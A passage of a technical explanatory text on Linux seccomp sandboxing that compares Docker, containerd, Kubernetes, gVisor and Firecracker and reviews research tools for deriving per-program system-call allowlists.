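A full chain can therefore earn about 30 times as much as the best-paid memory bug in a renderer. The comparison overstates the value of the sandbox, because the larger sum also pays for a renderer bug and for the work of making the whole attack run. The comparison also leaves out what governments and criminals would pay for a chain that Google doesn't know about.

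## Container profiles, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Chromium's developers can write a filter for each of its processes because they know what each one does, but the developers of a container system don't know which programs it will run. Docker starts a program in its own set of namespaces, together with the libraries and files it needs, and the program may be a database, a compiler or a game server. All containers on a host share its kernel, even though each looks like a separate machine from the inside, so a program that exploits a flaw in that kernel can reach the other containers and the host itself.

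A list meant for all of these programs must permit nearly every call that any ordinary program might make. Administrators can supply a shorter list generated for one program, but Docker recommends keeping the default profile.

### What Docker's profile permits

Docker's documentation calls the default profile "moderately protective". The profile is an allowlist, written as a text file of rules that Docker turns into a seccomp filter. The default verdict is ERRNO with the error EPERM, "operation not permitted", so a program that makes an unlisted call gets an error and keeps running. This suits unfamiliar programs, which can often work without the blocked call. However, it also lets an attacker try one forbidden call after another, which KILL_PROCESS would prevent.

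A September 2024 copy of the rules, Code Climate's *profiles/seccomp/default.json*, permits 352 calls by name unconditionally. About 60 of these names, such as "chown32", aren't in the 64-bit PC's table and serve mainly 32-bit programs. Of the roughly 370 calls in a current kernel, the profile therefore permits about 290 unconditionally, or about 300 including those it permits conditionally. Docker's documentation says the profile disables "around 44" calls out of more than 300, but the page has given that figure since at least February 2016. The kernel has gained many calls since then, and the profile now probably refuses closer to 70.

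The conditions take several forms:

| The rule depends on | Example | When the profile permits it |
|---|---|---|
| an argument | "clone" | if it creates no new namespace |
| an argument | "personality", which makes Linux imitate other systems | for five listed values |
| the kernel's version | "ptrace" | from Linux 4.8, which closed the bypass of filters |
| the processor | "modify_ldt", an old PC memory feature | on PCs only |
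| a capability | "reboot" | if the container has CAP_SYS_BOOT |
| a capability | "mount", "unshare", "bpf" and 20 others | if the container has CAP_SYS_ADMIN |

The rule for "clone" contains the number 2114060288, whose only set bits in binary are the seven flags that request new namespaces. The filter compares this number with the flags in the call's first argument and permits the call only if the program has set none of the seven. A program can therefore use "clone" to start a thread but not to create a user namespace. On IBM's s390 mainframes the flags are in the second argument, so the profile has a separate rule for those machines.

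Docker selects the capability rules when it starts a container. Ordinary containers don't have CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broadest capability. An administrator who grants it, perhaps so a program can mount a filesystem, also allows the other 22 calls in that group. Docker's "--privileged" option grants every capability and turns the filter off.

### Refusals that matter

Docker publishes its reasons for the main system calls it blocks. It blocks calls that use the kernel's keyring, a store for passwords and encryption keys, because Linux has no namespace for the keyring, so one container might reach another's keys. It blocks "open_by_handle_at", which opens a file without looking up its path, because the call made an old container escape possible. It blocks the three io_uring calls because of flaws that let programs break out of containers.

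For more than half of the calls in Docker's table, the documentation notes that the kernel already requires a capability that ordinary containers lack. Refusing "reboot", for example, adds as little to containment as Janus's refusal of "mount" did. The profile adds more when it blocks operations that require no capability, such as using the keyring, using io_uring and creating user namespaces. Blocking the creation of user namespaces is especially valuable because a process gains capabilities inside a new one.

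The published table is out of date in places. For example, it lists "clock_adjtime" as refused, but the profile's 2024 rules allow the call and rely on the kernel to stop a container from changing the clock.

### When Kubernetes applies a filter

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, doesn't normally filter system calls unless someone asks it to. On each machine it hands the work to a container runtime, often containerd, which has a default profile very close to Docker's. A copy from February 2026, containerd's *seccomp default*, permits 363 calls unconditionally: the 352 in Docker's 2024 list and 11 newer ones. To use it, the author of a pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together) adds these lines to the pod's description:

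```yaml
securityContext:
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

The result depends on the pod's settings and on an option of the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages each machine:

| Setting for the pod | Filter |
|---|---|
| no profile, kubelet option off (the default) | none |
| no profile, kubelet option on | the runtime's default |
| "RuntimeDefault" | the runtime's default |
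| "Localhost" | a profile stored on the machine |
| "Unconfined" | none |
| a privileged container | none, whatever else the pod requests |

The kubelet option became stable in Kubernetes 1.27, in 2023. It stays off unless an administrator enables it, because a filter introduced by an upgrade could break existing programs. A cluster can also reject pods that don't request a profile. The built-in "restricted" level requires one, while the less strict "baseline" level only forbids explicitly requesting "Unconfined", so a pod that omits the setting is still accepted and may run without a filter.

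Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* provides three profiles for administrators to download and try, including one that lists a few dozen calls for a particular program.

### New libraries on old lists

Docker's allowlist is generous, but it has still broken unchanged programs when their C library started using a newer system call. To support old kernels, C libraries try the new call first and fall back on an older one if the kernel returns ENOSYS ("not implemented"). Docker's filter returned EPERM for unlisted calls instead. EPERM means that the kernel supports the call but has refused this particular request, so the libraries didn't fall back on the older call.

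In 2020, Linux 5.8 added "faccessat2", a system call that checks whether a program may access a file. The following year, Alpine Linux 3.14, a small distribution popular in containers, began using it through its C library. On hosts with older Docker software, "make", a tool that runs the commands for building a program, then reported that it wasn't permitted to run "/bin/sh". The file's permissions were correct, but the filter had blocked the call to "faccessat2", and "make" treated the resulting error as the result of the access check.

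Adding a name to the profile doesn't always fix this. The program that starts the container, runc, uses libseccomp to translate names into numbers, and it skips any name that libseccomp doesn't recognise. A host with a new profile and an old libseccomp therefore still refuses the call. This is why the comments in containerd's profile list both the kernel and libseccomp versions needed for many of the newer calls. For example, "fchmodat2" needs Linux 6.6 and libseccomp 2.5.5.

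The trouble with "clone3" was more serious because it affected threads. Version 2.34 of the GNU C library, released in August 2021, began to use it. On an older Docker host, a program's attempt to start a thread went like this:

1. The program asks the library for a new thread, and the library calls "clone3".
2. The filter has no rule for "clone3", so the call fails with EPERM.
3. The library doesn't try "clone", because the error wasn't ENOSYS.
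4. The program gets no thread. The download tool curl, which uses a thread to look up host names, reported that the thread had failed to start.

In July 2021, Daniel Berrangé changed Docker's default profile to return ENOSYS for "clone3", as Chromium's baseline policy does, so that the library falls back on "clone". Permitting "clone3" would have let any container create the namespaces that the rule for "clone" forbids, because a filter can't check the flags of "clone3". Containerd also returns ENOSYS for "clone3".

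Runc's developers had already tried to solve the general problem, and Tianon Gravi's backport of Berrangé's change to an older Docker release quotes their explanation. Runc puts a small filter in front of the profile's rules, and this filter returns ENOSYS for any call numbered higher than all those in the profile. Linux mostly numbers new calls in order, so a higher number usually means that the call is newer than the profile. But "clone3" is number 435 and the profile already listed "faccessat2", number 439, so runc treated "clone3" as a call that had been deliberately left out.

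Other projects return ENOSYS for every call their profiles don't list. FreeIPA, a system for managing user accounts, changed its container profile to do this, and the description of the change, *seccomp profile*, cites many failures of the GNU C library in containers. Podman, an alternative to Docker, has the same default, and its profile lists the calls that should fail with EPERM instead. Programs then cope better with calls that the profile's writers didn't know about. The drawback is that the kernel may support a call that returns ENOSYS, so a developer may waste time looking for a newer kernel when the filter is the cause.

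Someone still has to review each new system call. In February 2024 Sebastiaan van Stijn added several to Docker's profile, partly to match containerd's. Contributors add others when a program breaks. The *Commit Graph* of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, records that Sören Tempel added "swapcontext", which exists only on PowerPC processors, after a failure in Alpine's automated tests.

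### Trying to close one kind of socket

Removing a permission is harder than adding one, because existing containers may depend on it. Docker's developers have struggled for years to restrict the "socket" call, whose first argument is a number that specifies the address family, or kind of connection. Most programs need only the families for internet and local connections, but the kernel supports dozens, and some of that code is old and little used.

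In 2017 Moby's developers blocked several obsolete socket families, then reverted the change. Justin Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* (2017) explains that 32-bit programs can also create sockets through "socketcall", an older call that takes its arguments from memory, so a filter can't check which family is being requested. Docker permits 32-bit calls, so any program could bypass the rule. The developers later blocked AF_VSOCK, a family that virtual machines use to communicate with their host. This broke programs for people on Docker 20.10, and the developers removed the rule from that version but kept it from 23.0 on.

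The problem became urgent on April 29, 2026, when researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel's encryption code that programs can reach through AF_ALG sockets. Few Linux distributions had a fix ready. *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* (Docker, 2026) describes how Docker's engineers responded.

On April 30, Moby's maintainers changed the profile to refuse the socket family AF_ALG (number 38). The profile already refused AF_VSOCK (number 40) through a rule that permitted every other family. Adding a similar rule for AF_ALG would have permitted every family, because each rule would permit the one the other excluded. According to Moby's *Releases*, the new profile instead has three rules, which permit numbers below 38, number 39 and numbers above 40.

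An hour later the developers blocked "socketcall" as well. Libseccomp automatically permits socket creation through "socketcall" whenever a profile permits "socket". A rule that returned EPERM couldn't override this, because EPERM was the profile's default verdict and runc discards rules that match the default. They had to return ENOSYS instead.

They expected this to affect only very old programs, but it cut off network access for many 32-bit ones, including programs written in Go, the game-server tool SteamCMD and Wine, which runs Windows software. On May 6 they withdrew the refusal and turned to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules that administrators use to set system-wide rules. Both check a socket when the kernel creates it, so they can refuse AF_ALG whichever call the program used. On a host with neither module, the route through "socketcall" stays open until the host runs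 a corrected kernel.

Docker has since used the same combination elsewhere. According to its *release notes* (2026), version 29.8.0 blocked access to AF_VSOCK through "socketcall" in September. Version 29.10.0, released on November 16, blocks obsolete socket families in both the AppArmor and seccomp profiles, more than nine years after Cormack gave up on blocking them with seccomp alone.

### gVisor answers the calls itself

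A general allowlist that permits fewer system calls exposes less of the kernel but breaks more programs. gVisor, which Google open-sourced in 2018, largely avoids this trade-off by keeping the program's calls away from the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that carries out Linux system calls using its own code for processes, memory, files and network connections. Docker and Kubernetes can start a container with gVisor's runtime instead of runc, without changes to the program inside.

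When a program under gVisor opens a settings file, the following happens:

1. The program makes the call "openat" as it would on any Linux system. In gVisor's default mode, a seccomp filter returns TRAP, so the host's kernel never carries out the call.
2. A signal handler that gVisor has placed in the process passes the request to the Sentry through shared memory.
3. The Sentry looks up the name in its own file tree and checks the permissions.
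4. If the file is on the host, the Sentry gets a host descriptor for it. Either a helper process called the Gofer opens the file, or the Sentry opens it beneath a directory that the Gofer has handed over.
5. The Sentry gives the program a descriptor number from its own table. The number has no meaning to the host's kernel.

Simpler requests stop at step 2 or 3. For example, when a program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own memory.

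The Sentry needs some services from the host, such as memory, threads and access to open files, and it runs under its own seccomp allowlist. In counts from 2019 and 2020, this list had roughly 50 to 70 calls, depending on whether gVisor or the host handled networking, while the Sentry offered programs more than 200. The list can be short because gVisor's developers wrote the only program that has to run under it, as Chromium's developers did for their renderers. The list doesn't include "execve", so an attacker who takes over the Sentry can't start another program on the host.

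To escape by this route, an attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry and then a second one in the host that can be reached through the calls on the short list. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors but not logic errors. It blocks Copy Fail, for example, because it doesn't implement AF_ALG sockets. A program that tries to open one gets an error, and the flawed encryption code in the host never runs. Under gVisor, however, the host still schedules the program's threads and manages its memory, and flaws in that code or in the processor could allow an attacker to bypass the Sentry.

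Speed is the main cost. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared gVisor with ordinary containers:

| Operation | How much slower under gVisor |
|---|---|
| simple system calls | 2.2 times |
| allocating memory | 2.5 times |
| large downloads | 2.8 times |
| opening files | 216 times |

Opening files was so slow because the Sentry had to exchange messages with the Gofer each time. The figures are old, and gVisor's developers have since replaced both the default way of intercepting system calls and the way the Sentry reaches files, largely to reduce this overhead. Long calculations still slow down very little, because ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, but a program that opens thousands of small files still incurs a delay for each one.

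gVisor can also break programs. The Sentry doesn't implement every call and option that Linux has, so software that depends on an unusual one may fail, much as it would under an allowlist. Most programs never notice, and some AI companies use gVisor to run code that their models write.

### Firecracker gives each program a kernel

Amazon decided against relying on containers for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. In *Firecracker* (2020), Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon Web Services explain why: blocking more system calls makes a container safer but limits the software it can run. They cite a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux 15.04 needs 224 system calls and 52 "ioctl" commands. Amazon wanted customers to be able to run unmodified Linux programs, and to fit thousands of them on one machine.

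Firecracker runs each customer's program in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, the guest kernel. It depends on KVM, the part of the host's kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features. Firecracker runs as an ordinary process on the host, one for each virtual machine, and supplies the few devices the guest needs, mainly a disk, a network card and a serial console. It is written in Rust, a memory-safe language. In 2020 it had about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU, a general-purpose program for the same job.

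When a program calls "read", the guest kernel handles the call. If the data isn't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel writes a request for a disk block into a queue and notifies the virtual disk. Firecracker, which runs on the host, picks up the request, reads the block from an already open disk-image file, and copies the data into the guest's memory. The host's kernel never receives the name of the file the program wanted. The program can make every call that the guest kernel supports, because none of them goes to the host.

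Before the guest starts, a companion program called the jailer puts Firecracker into its own namespaces, confines it to a nearly empty directory with chroot and takes away its privileges. Firecracker then installs a separate seccomp filter on each of its threads:

| Thread | Job | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| API | receives commands such as "start the machine" | connections on a local socket |
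| VMM | runs the virtual disk and network card | reading and writing open files |
| vCPU, one for each virtual processor | runs the guest's code | mostly an "ioctl" command that tells KVM to continue |

Agache and colleagues counted 24 permitted system calls in Firecracker's filter, with further checks on their arguments, and 30 "ioctl" commands, 22 of them for KVM. If a thread makes any other call, the filter returns TRAP, and Firecracker logs the violation and shuts down the virtual machine.

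Giving each Firecracker thread its own filter helps less than running the threads as separate processes would, because the threads share memory. An attacker who controls a vCPU thread may be able to change data the VMM thread uses and make it issue calls that the vCPU thread can't. A hijacked Firecracker process is therefore realistically limited to the calls that at least one of its filters permits, which is still a very short list.

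The 2020 paper reports that Firecracker uses less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine on top of the guest's own, compared with about 131 megabytes for QEMU. It can start running a customer's code within 125 milliseconds and create 150 machines a second on one host. Virtual machines had a reputation for being too large and too slow to start for this kind of service. Firecracker's weak point was disk access, at about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Its developers later added a faster disk engine based on io_uring, which requires allowing Firecracker to use an interface that Docker blocks in its containers.

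### What an attacker has to defeat

| | Container with Docker's profile | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| handles the program's calls | host kernel | Sentry | guest kernel |
| calls permitted to the host | about 300 | about 50 to 70, made by the Sentry | 24, made by Firecracker |
| main cost | very little | slower calls and file access | memory for a second kernel, slower disk |
| usual route to the host | one flaw in the host kernel | a flaw in the Sentry, then one in the host kernel | a flaw in the guest kernel, one in Firecracker, then one in the host kernel |

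The number of permitted calls only roughly measures the attack surface. One permitted call can lead to a lot of code, as "socket" did in Copy Fail. Firecracker's 24 permitted calls include "ioctl", which it uses to control KVM.

An attacker in a Firecracker machine could use Copy Fail to take complete control of an unpatched guest kernel. In an ordinary container, the flaw is dangerous to others because it changes the copies of files that the host keeps in memory for all its containers. A guest kernel keeps its own copies, so the damage is limited to that customer's machine. Some customers already run as administrator inside the guest, so they don't need the first flaw in the table's last row.

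An attacker who exploits a flaw in KVM doesn't have to get through Firecracker, the jailer or any of the filters, because KVM is part of the host's kernel and responds directly to what the guest's code does. Such flaws are rare, but in 2021 Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, described a full escape from a virtual machine to its host on AMD processors that used only a bug in KVM.

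## Working out which calls a program needs

Firecracker's developers could limit their filter to 24 calls because they wrote the program it confines. Most programs come without a list of the calls they need, and the people who run them often have only the compiled files. Researchers have therefore built tools that derive an allowlist by tracing a program as it runs or by analyzing its code.

### Observed, needed and reachable calls

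An allowlist for a particular program can be compared with three sets of system calls:

- The *observed* calls are those the program makes while someone tests it.
- The *needed* calls are those it makes in any legitimate use, however rare.
- The *reachable* calls are those that an analysis of its code finds it could make.

The ideal allowlist contains exactly the calls a program needs. No method can find these calls for every program. It would have to decide whether any given program ever reaches a given instruction, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Tests can miss needed calls, so a list based on them may be too short. An analysis is called *sound* if it never misses a needed call. In practice, a sound analysis also includes calls the program never makes.

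The made-up program below reads a note and saves a copy. The comments show the system calls each part makes, except those that load libraries and manage memory.

```c
void save_copy(void)   { /* openat, write, close */ }
void upload_copy(void) { /* socket, connect, sendto */ }

void (*output[])(void) = { save_copy, upload_copy };
int mode = 0;               /* no code ever changes this */

int main(void)
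{
    read_note();            /* read */
    output[mode]();         /* save_copy or upload_copy */
    if (disk_full)
        delete_partial();   /* unlink */
    return 0;               /* exit_group */
}
```

The array "output" holds two function pointers, which are variables that store a function's address. The developer planned an upload feature but never finished it, so "mode" is always 0 and the program always calls "save_copy".

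| Set | System calls | Number |
|---|---|---|
| observed, in tests with free disk space | read, openat, write, close, exit_group | 5 |
| needed | the same five and unlink | 6 |
| reachable, according to a typical analysis | the same six and socket, connect, sendto | 9 |

With the five-call list, the program works until the disk fills up. The error handler then calls "unlink", and the filter either kills the program or makes the call fail, which leaves a damaged copy behind. With the nine-call list, the program always works, but an attacker who takes it over can send the user's notes to a server.

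### Recording the calls a program makes

The simplest way to observe which system calls a program makes is to run it under strace. The kernel pauses the program at each call so that strace can record it. The developer runs as many tests as possible, traces any child processes too, and adds every recorded call to the allowlist. The pauses slow the program down. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) reports that a very simple call took about 17,100 processor cycles under a similar tracer, instead of 1,400.

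Seccomp's LOG action is a lighter-weight alternative. The developer installs a filter that allows the calls already known to be needed and returns LOG for all others, then extends the list from the kernel's log. The program can run this way for weeks in normal use, though the filter gives no protection during that time. When new entries stop appearing, the developer changes LOG to an action that refuses the call.

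Recording can also capture the arguments to each call. Wan, Lo and colleagues (2019) ran test cases in containers and turned the calls and arguments they observed into rules.

Longer tests don't necessarily find the missing calls. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Confine*, looked for calls in the web server Nginx that a trace would probably miss, and found three cases:

- Nginx deletes old files with "unlink" only when its cache is full. A test would have to request enough different files to fill the cache.
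- It calls "lstat" only to display a directory listing, which visitors usually see only if they type the address by hand.
- It calls "getsockopt" and "getsockname" only when an administrator replaces the running server with a new version without dropping connections.

Developers' own test suites leave gaps too. Canella and colleagues found that the suites executed 77% of the lines in the data stores memcached and Redis, and 59% in the video converter FFmpeg. The remaining lines don't necessarily make any new system calls, but they often include error handlers.

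*BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) uses tracing to generate container policies from recordings that take the container's environment into account.

### Finding the calls in the program's code

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it can find the "unlink" in an error handler even if the disk never fills up. For a compiled program on a 64-bit PC, it usually goes like this:

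1. The tool collects the program file and the libraries it names, since most system-call instructions are in the C library.
2. It translates the machine code back into readable instructions and works out where each function begins and ends.
3. It starts at the program's entry point and follows every direct call to another function. The result is a *call graph*, a map of which functions can call which. In the invented program, this step finds "read_note" and "delete_partial".
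4. It adds the possible targets of indirect calls. The line "output[mode]()" becomes an instruction that jumps to whatever address a register holds. A common solution is to assume that the jump can lead to any function whose address the program stores somewhere, which adds both "save_copy" and "upload_copy".
5. It searches all the functions found so far for the instruction that enters the kernel.
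6. For each such instruction, it works backward to find the number in the register rax. Often the previous instruction loads a constant, such as 41 for "socket".
7. It combines the numbers into a list and generates a filter.

Function pointers cause many of the unneeded entries, because one indirect call can make the analysis include dozens of functions that the program would never call from there. Missing entries often come from wrappers, which are functions that receive the system-call number as an argument. The C library has one named "syscall". The instruction inside it can make any system call, and the number comes from elsewhere in the program, so a tool that examines only the nearby instructions won't find it.

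### Four tools from 2020 to 2024

Four earlier tools follow roughly these steps but handle the difficult ones differently. *sysfilter*, a 2020 paper by DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues from Brown University, concentrates on function pointers. Its tool drops a function if the program stores that function's address only in code that can never run. It can't drop "upload_copy", because "main" uses the array that contains the function's address.

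Chestnut, the tool by Canella and colleagues, can analyze source code while compiling it. When it does, it matches pointers to functions by type, so a pointer to a function that takes a number can't lead to one that takes a file name. This doesn't help with "upload_copy" either, since both functions in the array have the same type. Chestnut added about 8 seconds to the compilation of Nginx. An earlier tool that tried to work out what each pointer could contain had increased the compile time from 1 minute to 83. Chestnut also has a separate component for compiled programs, and an optional tracer that corrects the resulting list.

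Confine, also from 2020, produces lists for whole containers, so it first identifies the programs a container runs. It starts the container, records every program launched in the first 30 seconds, and analyzes those programs statically. To save work, it maps each C library function to its system calls once, using the library's source code, and then checks which functions each program imports.

*B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on finding the system-call number in the register. It uses symbolic execution, which runs code with symbols in place of unknown values. B-Side starts just before a system-call instruction and executes forward to it. If the number is still unknown, it starts again from further back until some instruction supplies a constant. This works even if the program stores the number in memory along the way. If starting from the beginning of the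 surrounding function still doesn't reveal the number, B-Side treats the function as a wrapper and examines each place that calls it.

| Tool | Tested on | Calls allowed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | about 33,800 programs from Debian, a Linux distribution | median 90 of 347 | no list for about 10% |
| Confine | 150 Docker images | at most 181 of 326 in about half the images | 4 images |
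| Chestnut | 18 programs | average 47 of 349 from source code, 61 from compiled files | some missing calls, which the tracer added |
| B-Side | 557 Debian programs | average 43 | no list for 21%, mostly because the analysis exceeded three hours |

The averages aren't directly comparable. Ten of Chestnut's 18 programs were tiny utilities such as "cat", and B-Side's average rises to 55 for programs that load shared libraries, as most do. The results for Nginx alone give a better comparison:

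| Source of the list | Calls for Nginx |
|---|---|
| recorded in Chestnut's tests | 51 |
| recorded in tests by Wan's group | 76 |
| B-Side | 93 |
| Chestnut, from the compiled file | 106 |
| sysfilter | 128 |
| Confine, for the whole container | 160 |

The researchers used different versions and settings, and Confine's figure includes the calls that Docker and the container's startup programs need. Even so, static analysis consistently produces longer lists than testing, and its lists differ considerably from one another. An administrator can't tell from any of these lists how many calls Nginx needs.

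### Checking the lists

The sysfilter, Confine and Chestnut papers report tests of whether programs still worked under the generated filters. Sysfilter had the best reported results, with 411 programs passing about 38,500 tests from their developers' own suites, although DeMarinis and colleagues left out tests that made a program run arbitrary other programs. Confine failed for three containers with Go programs because it could not analyze their source code, and for the search engine Elasticsearch, which makes some system calls directly from Java.

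Chestnut's analysis of compiled files missed 13 calls that the SQLite database made during testing. Canella and colleagues attribute such omissions to unfinished parts of their prototype. They also ran a website on Nginx for six months under a filter generated from source code, with no violations. This was a light test, since the site received about 100,000 requests in that time, or roughly 550 a day.

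Thévenon and colleagues instead ran the test suites of six popular programs under strace and compared the recorded calls with the lists from B-Side, sysfilter and Chestnut. B-Side's lists contained every recorded call, while the other two tools' lists omitted some. Like the other groups' tests, this comparison cannot reveal a call that both the test suite and the analysis missed. Thévenon and colleagues acknowledge that no tool for compiled programs, including their own, can guarantee a complete list.

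A tool's results can also differ greatly when other researchers run it. In B-Side's evaluation, Chestnut found more than 268 calls for Nginx, compared with 106 in its own paper. Canella and colleagues, who developed Chestnut, reported that sysfilter found only 12 calls for Redis because it had discarded the program's main function. They had given sysfilter a statically linked file. By default, such files don't meet its stated requirement that the code can run at any memory address, though they considered that requirement unnecessary.

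### How many kernel flaws the lists block

Each group also compared its lists with known flaws in the Linux kernel. A flaw counted as blocked if the list left out a call that an attacker would need to reach it:

- DeMarinis and colleagues checked 23 flaws. The share of programs that could still reach a flaw ranged from 0.09% to 64%.
- Ghavamnia and colleagues found that Confine blocked 51 flaws in addition to the 25 that Docker's default profile blocked.
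- Canella and colleagues checked 175 flaws. Chestnut blocked more than 80% of them for the small utilities but fewer than 40% for the larger programs.
- Thévenon and colleagues checked 36 flaws. On average, B-Side's lists protected 90% of programs against each one.

Confine's total of 51 includes every flaw it blocked in at least one of the 150 images. Of these flaws, 26 involve "ioctl", which Confine could block in only one image. It blocked only seven of the flaws in more than 130 images.

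The results depend mostly on how common a call is. Few programs need "bpf" or "ptrace", so nearly every list blocks flaws that require them. Flaws in "setsockopt", which adjusts network connections, remain reachable from more than half of sysfilter's programs and almost half of B-Side's. An attacker who knows a program's allowlist can look for a flaw in a call it permits.

Another weakness of Confine is that it writes its result as a blocklist, so its containers can use any call that a newer kernel adds. The same analysis could produce an allowlist instead.

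### Checking doubtful calls at run time

Checking a static list's doubtful entries while the program runs could make the list stricter. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents sysverify, a tool that does this. Its static analysis works much like that of earlier tools and produces an ordinary seccomp filter. Sysverify adds a kernel module that intercepts suspicious calls that the filter permits.

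When one function calls another, the processor leaves a return address on the stack, an area of the program's memory. The module reads these addresses to reconstruct the path through the library's functions that led to the system call. It allows the call only if the path matches one from the static analysis. An attacker who jumps directly to a system-call instruction would usually leave the wrong addresses on the stack.

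Zhan and colleagues tested 100 programs. The static lists permitted about 87 of 335 calls on average, but the programs made only about 14 when run repeatedly with different inputs. Sysverify can check either of two groups:

| Calls checked | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| those the program may reach through function pointers, about 39 per program | no program made any of them |
| all those that the program rarely makes | some programs did, with MySQL making up to seven |

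All 100 programs worked in both modes, with an average slowdown of about 1%. Most of the 39 calls that no program made are probably unnecessary, but "unlink" would also have looked unnecessary in the invented program until the disk filled up. Sysverify handles this case better than a list based on tests would, because it can permit a rare call that arrives by an expected path.

But an attacker may control the memory that holds the stack. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can forge enough of the stack could get past the module's check, and they suggest compiling a customized C library so that attackers can't easily predict its addresses. The module also checks each suspicious call only once and permits it from then on, so an attacker could call "unlink" unchecked after the program's first legitimate use of it. The prototype ran on Linux 5.8, from 2020.

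*RSDS* (2020) had already combined both kinds of analysis to draw up lists for containers, and removed between 69% and 86% of the calls that Docker's default profile permitted.

### Using the program's configuration

The calls a program needs also depend on its settings. Nginx needs "lstat" only if the administrator has turned on directory listings, but an analysis of the program alone must include the call in case they are on. C2C ("configuration-to-code"), which Ghavamnia and other researchers at Stony Brook University presented in 2022, uses the settings to shorten the list.

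C2C first analyzes the source code to find the variables that hold the program's settings and the branches that depend on them. It then removes from the call graph the branches that the settings in the configuration file rule out, and looks for system calls only in the remaining code. For example, if directory listings are off, C2C removes the branch that produces them, and "lstat" can come off the list if nothing else uses it. In the invented program, C2C could remove the three network calls if "mode" were a setting in a configuration file.

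The shorter list is correct only for those settings. If the administrator later turns on directory listings, someone has to generate a new filter and restart the server, because a running process can't loosen its filter.

### Is the list minimal?

An allowlist can be minimal only for particular code, settings and uses, and several common program features change these or hide them from the analysis. Developers of these tools still sometimes describe their results as minimal. In related work on small connected devices, Zhan, Yu and colleagues write in *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) that their tool "minimizes the OS attack surface" by allowing only necessary calls and arguments.

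**Plugins.** Many programs load extra libraries while running, often chosen by a setting or by the user. DeMarinis and colleagues could determine which library a program would load in only about 37% of cases. B-Side requires the user to supply the names, and Confine checks which libraries a running program has loaded, so it can miss one that the program loads later. Even looking up a host name can involve a plugin. On many Linux systems, the file `nsswitch.conf` determines which library does the lookup, so editing one line of it can make a correct list incomplete. Fewer than 10% of B-Side's test programs loaded libraries while running, but they included Nginx.

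**Interpreters.** A Python script makes its system calls through the Python interpreter. Confine analyzes the interpreter, so a script that adds two numbers gets the same list as a web server written in Python. B-Side leaves interpreters out. A tool can analyze the script as well, as researchers have done for PHP. Lei and Shue, in *Making (Only) the Right Calls*, object that earlier PHP filters still permit every call the application could make at any point, and they propose filters that depend on what the application is doing at the time. None of this helps if the script doesn't exist yet when someone draws up the list, as with code written by an AI agent.

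**Library updates.** An allowlist reflects the system calls made by one version of the C library. Ghavamnia and colleagues found that functions with the same name sometimes make different calls in the GNU library and musl, so they analyzed the two separately. Updating either library can also change which calls a function makes, as happened when the GNU library began using `clone3`. If an update stops using an older call, that call may stay on the list unnecessarily. Someone has to repeat the analysis after each update, even if the program hasn't changed.

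**Programs that launch other programs.** A new program inherits the filter of the one that started it, so the first program's list must include every call the second needs. Two commands in the version-control tool Git crashed under Chestnut's filters for this reason, until the tracer added the missing calls. In an example from DeMarinis and colleagues, a program that needs four calls starts one that needs 16, so the first program's list must contain 18 calls, most of which it never makes itself. The second program can install a stricter filter when it starts, but the first can't, because the second would inherit it. To build the first program's list, a tool also has to know which program it will launch, and sysfilter could determine this for only about 30% of the "execve" calls it examined.

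*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) lets programs exchange filters instead of only adding stricter ones, so each program can have its own list. The design slowed real-world programs by at most 1.71%, but it requires a modified kernel.

An allowlist that contains only the calls a program needs can still permit unnecessary operations if it doesn't restrict the calls' arguments. In their work on connected devices, Zhan and colleagues recorded which kernel functions ran when a program called "socket" with nine combinations of address family and socket type. The calls reached 299 functions in total, and 214 when restricted to local connections. Their tool tries to determine statically which argument values a program needs by following them from the program through the C library. As with the calls themselves, it has to allow every value it can't rule out.

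## Filters that tighten as a program runs

An allowlist that covers a program's whole life has to contain every call the program ever makes. When the Apache web server starts, it reads its settings, claims a network port and creates worker processes, which takes powerful calls such as "bind", "listen" and "execve". The workers may then spend weeks reading requests and sending replies, which doesn't require those calls. Attackers usually strike in this second phase, because they attack by sending requests, and a single allowlist leaves the startup calls available to them.

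OpenBSD programs restrict themselves further by dropping pledge promises after startup. A Linux program can install a second, stricter seccomp filter at the same point, but its developer has to know where startup ends and which calls the program needs afterwards.

### Splitting a server's life in two

Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020), automated most of this work for servers written in C:

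1. Someone who knows the server names the function where serving begins. In Apache this is "child_main", which every worker runs.
2. The tool builds a call graph from the source code.
3. It follows the graph from that function and collects every system call the server can still reach.
4. A seccomp filter installed at that point refuses all other calls.

Function pointers were again the main difficulty. For one pointer in Apache, a standard analysis found 136 possible targets, of which only seven were real. Ghavamnia and colleagues pruned the false ones with checks on argument types and stored addresses, much like those in Chestnut and sysfilter. This cut Nginx's call graph from about 38,200 connections to 11,500. Without the pruning, "execve" would have stayed on Apache's serving list. The analysis took three minutes for the web server Lighttpd and more than nine hours for the name server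 Bind.

| Server | Calls on a whole-life list | Calls while serving |
|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 |
| Apache | 105 | 79 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 |
| Bind | 127 | 85 |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 |
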